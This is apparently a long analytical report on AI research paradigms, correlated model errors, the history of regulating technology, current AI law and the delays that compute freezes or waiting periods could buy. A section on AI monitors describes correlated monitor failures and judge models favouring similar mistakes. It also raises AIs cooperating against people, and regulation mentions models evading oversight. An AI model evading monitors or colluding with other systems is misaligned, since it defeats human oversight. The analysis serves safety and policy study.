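How similar two models are also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used a different measure across 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

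Copies of one model add even less independent judgement. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different model families would be equivalent to about 2.2. A company that used millions of copies of one model as researchers would gain a lot of labour but few independent opinions.

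The paper's title names preference optimization, the training that teaches models which answers people prefer, as the cause. Hossain and colleagues tested a form of this training on three small models, and the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Small models may not behave like frontier ones, but the result suggests that this kind of training isn't the whole explanation.

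### Whether models have the same ideas

Proposing experiments is more like answering open-ended questions than taking a multiple-choice test, so shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests don't show whether AI researchers would propose the same experiments. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 prompts with many possible good answers and collected 50 responses per model to each. They then scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Pairs from different models answering the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while responses to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2.

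Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same prompt will score as highly similar even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. They found that such pairs typically scored about 0.7. Shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses to a prompt asking for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

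Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study can't show that models are less varied than people. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison and found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably made the responses more varied. A laboratory that wanted its AI researchers to explore neglected ideas might get some of that variety by prompting for it.

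### Whether different paradigms would converge

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and two inputs are similar to the network when their lists are close. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and data. The models that could do more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. Better language models also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

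Huh and colleagues concluded that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have less room to differ. If they are right, variety between paradigms might be temporary, because successful systems would come to represent the world in much the same way, however they learned.

Later work has weakened the evidence for this. Huh and colleagues compared text and images using only 1,024 pairs, a set so small that the closest match for a photo of a car may be any other car. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs. In the larger set, an image model could find a car in the same pose, while a language model could find a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' ten closest matches fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The matches agreed on broad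 categories but not on finer distinctions.

Larger networks can score as more similar by chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for overall convergence disappeared, though models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction can remove the sign of convergence, so the question is still open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

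Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between models of the same type stayed high in the larger sets. A vision model may therefore add more variety to a group of language models than another language model would. It is less clear what a world model would add. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers had hardly studied convergence in these models, which predict the effects of actions.

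### What more approaches do to the odds

Suppose that each of $n$ independent approaches has the same chance $p$ of leading to an intelligence explosion within some period, such as ten years. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 10%, this is 41% for five approaches and 65% for ten. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the real chances.

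| Independent approaches | At least one succeeds | Exactly one succeeds | Two or more succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% | 26% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% | 61% |

Adding approaches makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but it also makes a successful approach more likely to have a rival. If at least one of five approaches succeeds, there is an 80% chance that only one does. With 20 approaches, that chance falls to 31%.

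This benefit depends on having enough approaches. If each has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of exactly one success rises until there are nine or ten approaches, then falls. A few extra approaches could therefore increase both the risk of an explosion and the risk of a sole winner. A sole winner still wouldn't necessarily become a single runaway, since other developers might copy the successful approach.

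Approaches are also unlikely to be equally promising. If language models had a 50% chance of success and four alternatives had 2% each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54%, so the alternatives would hardly matter. They would matter more if governments stopped work on language models. The chance would then fall to 8%, but it would rise to 34% if money and researchers moved to the alternatives and raised each one's chance to 10%. A rule against one method is therefore easier to get around when researchers can switch to others.

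### When approaches succeed or fail together

The formula can be badly wrong if the approaches aren't independent. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that used language models to pick the top 25% of job applicants for interviews. If the choices had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each company used a model picked at random, about 20% were. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of this agreement was error, but the formula would still have been wrong by a factor of more than 60.

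AI paradigms might depend on a shared condition in the same way, such as a large enough supply of chips. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the condition holds. If it does, each approach has a 50% chance of success, and if it doesn't, none can succeed. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of ten approaches succeeds is about 20%, compared with 65% if they were independent, and adding more approaches can't raise it above 20%.

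The correlation in this example is 0.44. By the formula Hossain and colleagues use, ten approaches with that correlation count as two independent ones, which would give 19%, almost the same answer. Nobody has measured the real correlation between research paradigms, and correlations between test errors can't substitute for it.

In the example, correlation also reduces the chance that exactly one approach works from 39% to 0.2%, because if one works, several others almost certainly do too. Similar technologies could therefore make an intelligence explosion less likely, but more likely to involve many developers if it happens.

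A fixed research budget weakens the effect of variety as well. Suppose ten approaches share the money that five had before. If halving an approach's budget cuts its chance of success from 10% to 5%, the overall chance is 40%, slightly less than the 41% for five. If each chance falls only to 7%, the overall chance rises to 52%. But if an approach needs a very expensive training run before it works at all, splitting the money might leave none with enough. This last case seems most relevant to frontier AI, where training runs are large, though a new paradigm might need much less computing power to show promise.

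### Varied systems as checks on one another

The best argument for variety is that different systems could catch each other's failures. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, about 6% would. The second monitor would still help, but far less than one would expect from testing each monitor separately.

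Buying a second AI monitor from another company may not provide an independent check. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. An AI monitor might therefore approve a mistake by another company's model because it would have made the same one.

Less similar checkers exist, but they tend to be weaker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On general questions, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On safety questions, where the frontier models were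 less accurate, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%. Weaker models seem most useful on tasks where the stronger ones don't have a large advantage.

Someone also has to know which system to believe, because a group of AIs can produce the right answer without anyone being able to pick it out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples first. That could work for finding security flaws, because experts can confirm that a flaw is real, but it would be much harder for research that no person understands.

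If the systems act on their own, their goals matter too. Wu argued that several powerful AIs with different goals would be safer than one, because if one tried to exterminate humanity, others might stop it to keep it from becoming more powerful. This wouldn't work if similar training gave them all the same harmful goal, or if they gained more by cooperating against people than by opposing each other.

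Even reliable checks would slow an intelligence explosion only if a warning could stop the work. A developer could ignore a warning from a rival's AI, and would have good reason to suspect that it served the rival's interests. An independent inspector with several different models would be more credible, but would need access to the company's internal research and the authority to halt it.

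## What regulation has slowed in the past and what AI law reaches now

An inspector can halt a company's research only if a law allows it, and that law will delay an intelligence explosion only if developers can't easily evade it. Governments have delayed some technologies for decades and failed to delay others. The cases below differ in how much people stood to gain from going ahead, how easily outsiders could see what they were doing, and how many people had to obey.

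### Five attempts at restraint

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | Visibility | Who had to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Very high | A few utilities in each country | Slow growth or decline in many countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high for a threatened state | Fairly high | Every state | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Human reproductive cloning | Low | Low | Any well-equipped clinic | No confirmed birth |
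| Genetically modified crops | Moderate | High | A few seed companies and many farmers | Rare in Europe, common in the Americas |
| British textile machinery | Very high | Low | Every skilled worker and exporter | The machines spread anyway |

American utilities ordered no nuclear reactors for nearly thirty years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Worldwide, nuclear power's share of electricity fell from about 17.5% in 1996 to about 9% in recent years. Regulation was only one cause, because building costs were already rising before the accident and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Nuclear power was also fairly easy to give up because coal and gas could supply the same electricity, whereas a company that gave up frontier AI would have no equally good substitute.

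Countries had much more to gain from nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Inspections helped, as did American promises to defend allies, which gave those allies less reason to build their own bombs. But the treaty mainly restrained countries that had no weapons yet. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. An AI treaty that worked the same way would keep out new developers while the leaders kept racing, which would make a single runaway more likely and hardly delay an intelligence explosion.

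Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person since. The main reason is probably that a doctor who tried would risk a career for very little, since few people want a clone and Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs. Enforcement probably matters less, because a private clinic could hide the attempt. One scientist, He Jiankui, did take that risk in the related field of gene editing. He announced in 2018 that he had produced the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. His violation affected a few children, whereas a single violation of an AI ban could produce a system that others copy.

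The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and it later let member states ban their cultivation. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. These restrictions worked because inspectors can test seed and a few companies sell most of it. They didn't stop farmers in the United States and Brazil from planting genetically modified crops on an enormous scale, and Europe buys their soybeans as animal feed.

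The failure in the table is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery from other countries. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes how Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament repealed the bans. The policy failed because the gain was huge and a mechanic could memorize the design.

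But Britain wanted to keep its lead and never tried to slow its own factories. Its failure is therefore better evidence that a leading country will struggle to keep a valuable technology secret than that a government can't slow a technology at home.

### Closer to arms control than to nuclear energy

Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could prevent explosive economic growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% a year. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Arms control exists, but it is patchy and hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. They point to the size of the incentive, since AI that could replace most human labour would be worth far more than a new source of electricity and might also give a country an overwhelming military advantage.

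They concede that regulation looks more plausible than it did a decade earlier, because progress now depends so heavily on computing power, and that a visible AI failure might frighten governments into acting. But better hardware and algorithms keep weakening any limit on compute, so governments would need ever more surveillance to enforce it. Human-level intelligence needs very little energy, as the human brain shows, and tracking every machine that used so little would be hopeless.

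Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, though they accept that it may delay such growth. Blocking it would mean holding growth near its historical rate for several decades, so their conclusion is consistent with a delay of five years. They also admit that the historical evidence is thin, since people have invented hardly any technologies that could raise output tenfold.

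Frontier AI has a mixed score on the three questions in the table. The incentive to build it is at least as strong as for nuclear weapons. The data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not. Few organisations would have to comply at first, which makes a restriction easier to start, but the strong incentive makes it hard to keep in place for long. This suggests that regulation is more likely to delay frontier AI than to prevent it permanently.

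### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Regulation looks strong if the examples are cloning and nuclear power, but weak if the example is spinning machines. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. It aims to find out when concern about such harms can overcome a strong incentive.

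The definition is useful because it excludes many apparent successes. A utility that cancelled a reactor because it had become too expensive, or a clinic that saw no market for clones, wasn't resisting a temptation. But the project collects only cases of restraint, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it fails. A fairer test would start with every technology that governments tried to restrict and count how often they succeeded.

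Even that test would be biased, because governments are more willing to restrict things that few powerful people want. If people had little incentive to resist most of the restrictions that succeeded, the success rate would be a poor guide to AI. Failures are also easier to notice than some successes, because historians can study smuggled machines, while a quiet decision not to develop a technology leaves few records.

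### What AI laws can stop today

The European Union's AI Act is the strictest AI law now in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw the model from the market.

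This gives the Commission real power over release but mostly indirect power over development. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and a company that expects to lose European customers has reason to take more care. But the Act contains no explicit power to halt a training run. An American company that lost its European sales would have less money for research but could continue training models.

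California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. No official can refuse permission for a release or a training run.

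SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework, so it could indirectly slow a developer whose framework includes a promise to pause. However, the company can revise its framework if it publishes the change within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, which shows that such promises may not hold when circumstances change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration identifies these developers but doesn't require them to get permission. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think a federal draft published in June borrowed from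 all three states' laws.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. These promises could in principle affect research as well as products, because they concern how a company runs itself. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

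In May 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, the US administration was discussing requiring government clearance for certain frontier models before release, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. A presidential adviser compared the proposal to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. It would have been a much stronger check on products than anything in state law, but like Amodei's June plan, it applied to releases and not to a company's own research.

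### Models that only the company uses

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the European, Californian and New York laws and one federal bill treat models that only their developers use. These models matter most for an intelligence explosion, and they often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Staff may use a variant trained to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

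The Californian and New York laws require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers also have to review their assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It might mean a thousand copies writing code for a month, or ten researchers relying on one copy for a week. The developer has to decide, and one in a hurry has an obvious reason to choose a high threshold.

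European law may cover more. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use" in the EU, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for this exemption, but nobody has tested where the exemption ends. It is also doubtful that the law would cover a model used only by researchers in San Francisco.

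Another gap is that a model can change substantially between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then trains it on the company's own code, connects it to new tools and lets it direct other models. By March the model may be far more capable, even though each change was small enough for the company to call it immaterial. Public products usually have numbered versions, which give regulators obvious times to check them, but an internal system can change every day. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

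Regulators would also have trouble checking what they received. California and New York ask for summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither has an independent way to verify the claims. In Europe, companies must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities when it goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a high-level description of its safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

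The federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows why stronger powers might not be enough. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know that the developer had a powerful model, and a model used only inside the company has no outside customers, reviewers or journalists who might tell them. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once the model left the company.

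Employees could fill some of this gap. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it. New York's law has no equivalent protection. Whistleblowers still have to recognise a problem and risk their careers. They would also be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know what was happening.

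These gaps could make a strict law on model releases counterproductive. If regulators check public models thoroughly and internal ones barely at all, a developer has more reason to keep its best model internal, where rivals can't access it, without slowing its research.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as important work the company relies on, whatever the company calls it. Regulators could instead limit the total computing power used to run a model before it is assessed. The first rule would fit the risk better but depend on what companies admit. A compute limit would be easier to check, but might catch a harmless model that many employees use and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly. Either rule would work better with inspectors on site or logs of every significant change to a model.

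### Compliance costs and the number of rivals

Rules can also slow progress by discouraging some companies from competing. Many compliance costs don't grow in proportion to a company's size. The June federal draft would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which would be 73% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, just large enough for the rule to apply, and 0.7% for a company with $50 billion.

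Privacy law provides some evidence that this can happen. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and other tools. In the week after Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Training frontier AI is a very different business, because a developer that can spend billions of dollars on chips can probably also afford an auditor.

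Most legislators have tried to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would base a developer's duties on its size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. As with Anthropic's proposed thresholds, the duties could still take effect just as a company became a serious rival. The French developer Mistral complained that some incumbents were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors", according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Mistral is one of those competitors, so it has its own interest in making that complaint.

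A law that drove some companies out of the market would have conflicting effects. In the patent-race models, each extra rival brings an invention forward, so the law would delay it, even if nobody intended that. But the remaining companies would have fewer rivals able to catch up or keep them in check. A government that wanted delay without one company pulling far ahead would therefore need rules that slowed the leaders at least as much as the companies behind them.

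### When rivals agree to slow down

American competition law makes it legally dangerous for AI companies to agree with each other to slow development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade unreasonably. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts judge some agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Others, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means that the court won't consider whether they had good effects.

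If several developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, the agreement could count as a restriction on output under antitrust law. They might not be able to defend it by arguing that it made AI safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poorly made and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful.

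Antitrust risk therefore depends heavily on how companies cooperate. They can probably share technical information about cyberattacks, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns. Holland & Knight think a court would view an agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together. Agreements to limit training compute, or the use of AI to improve AI, would be much harder to defend, though these limits would do the most to delay an intelligence explosion.

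On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that an agreed slowdown would leave customers with less valuable products. They object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

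Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin giving the public more confidence in its safety without waiting for a waiver. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI company staff, which asked the government to support a global slowdown.

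The letter looks like weak evidence of an illegal agreement, because American courts have protected competitors' right to lobby together since 1961. The public endorsements aren't a contract either, and a company may lawfully do what its rival announces if it decides independently. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against discussing pace with a rival, because a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

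*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were enough, as did Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division. Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering new guidance. Companies can already ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

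Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the same division, said AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe. That answer works well if the danger lies in one company's product, which the company can fix alone, but poorly if the danger is the speed of the whole field, which no developer can reduce much alone. The plaintiffs' preference for individual accountability has the same weakness. If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a law that forbids agreements between them rules out the most direct way to escape it.

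A broad exemption would still be risky, because outsiders would find it hard to tell talks about safety from talks about protecting profits. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The antitrust problem largely disappears if Congress sets the pace, because a company that obeys a federal statute isn't making an agreement with its rivals.

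### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. From January, they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

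These majorities are too small to make law on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

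House leaders disagreed about whether to slow AI down. In September the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is expected to be speaker in the new House, called for immediate action, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

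The FRONTIER Act seems the most likely basis for a law because it already has supporters in both parties. It would require audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if any of these created an "imminent catastrophic risk". That emergency power would close much of the gap in state law. But it wouldn't allow a gradual slowdown, because the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time the evidence was clear, research might already be moving too fast for an order to help.

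The bill has progressed slowly. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. By 1 December, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which would give regulators information about the feedback loop itself that they now receive only in fragments.

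The two authors also have to settle what happens to state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Its own transparency and audit rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have had one set of rules to follow instead of several, but states could not have imposed stricter ones while Congress argued. Trahan's new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

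More radical bills would ban superintelligence or prohibit recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. They have little chance of surviving a veto, but they may make the FRONTIER Act look moderate. A new AI safety caucus in the House has leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their responsibilities. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees.

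## How much time limits on computing power, waiting periods and capability thresholds would buy

Congress or an international agreement could slow AI development by freezing the computing power that developers use for training, making them wait before they use a new model to help build the next one, or blocking models that pass a certain level of capability. The laws now in force do none of this, so any estimate of the delay has to be calculated from growth rates.

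### A freeze on training compute

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. If training compute were frozen, algorithms could still improve, so progress would slow but not stop.

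Suppose that compute grows by a factor $C$ each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $E$, and that doubling either one has the same effect on capability. Under a freeze, the progress that used to take one year takes

$$1+\frac{\ln C}{\ln E}$$

years. With $C$ equal to 5, the arithmetic gives these results.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Time for one year's progress under a freeze | Delay from a five-year freeze |
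|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 6-fold | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Its central estimate of algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, but the range runs from no progress to 50-fold, slightly below the rate in the last row. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale, and would have gained an estimated 0.3 with compute held fixed. At that slower rate, a year's gain would take about 1.8 years, close to the figure in the sixfold row.

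*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) implies a much longer delay. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. By the same arithmetic, a year's progress would take more than five years if compute were frozen. This estimate leaves out the methods that developers keep to themselves, which can make a large difference. The compute needed for more modest capabilities also fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so a freeze might hold back the best models while weaker ones needed less and less compute.

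All these estimates may be out of date, because AI now does more of the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose compute still grows fivefold a year and algorithms used to improve threefold a year. METR estimates that total progress is now 1.9 times as fast, which would require algorithms to improve about 34-fold a year. With a freeze on compute, a year's progress would then take only a year and a half, and Anthropic would still progress about 30% faster than it did before October 2025, when compute was growing.

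An improvement as large as 34-fold suggests that the index METR relied on, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, overstates the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put the stretched year between 1.8 and 1.2 years. A freeze might also affect some companies more than others. OpenAI attributes its acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

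### Fewer chips, fewer improvements

The table assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with a fixed supply of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. An earlier study estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model, they could account for a gain of less than 10 times.

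Most of the rest seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at reaching an easy target, but 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data.

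So some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may come from growing compute, which brings out the advantages of an old idea. If half of a threefold yearly improvement (again on a logarithmic scale) depended on compute growth, a year's progress would take 4.9 years under a freeze instead of 2.5. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to the far larger frontier models is a long extrapolation. Even so, the results suggest that the table underestimates the delay.

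The effect also depends on what the rule limits. A cap on the size of each training run would still let developers buy more chips for experiments and so keep improving their algorithms. A cap on total compute would restrict those experiments too.

A cap on pretraining alone would be easy to get around. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Developers can use more compute for reinforcement learning, or let a finished model work longer on each answer. A freeze would have to cover all these uses to have the effect in the table.

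### When the freeze ends

If chip factories keep running during a freeze on training, developers can stockpile hardware they aren't yet allowed to use. If their compute grows fivefold a year, they would have 25 times as much after a two-year freeze. In the threefold case, they would have made about 0.8 years of progress during the freeze, and the remaining 1.2 years' worth could arrive with the next large training run. People would get two calmer years, then a jump that left them less time to adapt than steady progress would have.

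Such a reserve can be large. Transformer reports that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If most of them were H100s, which he considers about three times as good as A100s, OpenAI had roughly 60 times the computing power used to train GPT-4. If a rule had capped training runs at GPT-4's size until then, OpenAI could have used half its chips to train a model with 30 times the compute in the same number of days once it was lifted, though he thought tying up that many chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible".

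Developers who expected a long freeze might buy fewer chips, which would shrink the reserve. But chips would still get better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so after five years the same money would buy about 3.7 times as much computing power.

Better methods also accumulate during a delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, according to Mynavi News. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12% less compute for the same result, so the company makes up part of the lost time. A government could prevent a sudden jump when a freeze ends by raising the limit gradually, or by restricting chip production during the freeze.

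A freeze would delay progress less once AI had automated its own research. If algorithms improved ten times as fast as the threefold annual rate, progress that would otherwise take a year would take less than 14 months under a freeze, unless the shortage of chips slowed the research itself.

### A wait between one model and the next

A waiting period, by contrast, becomes stricter as research speeds up. Anthropic's 14-day trial period starts when the company finishes training a new frontier model, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He argues that even a limited delay prevents a company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

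If research stopped completely during the wait, the time between models would grow as follows. The 75-day figure is the midpoint of Amodei's range.

| Time between models without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% longer | 41% longer |
| 3 months | 15% longer | 82% longer |
| 1 month | 47% longer | 3.5 times as long |
| 1 week | 3 times as long | 12 times as long |

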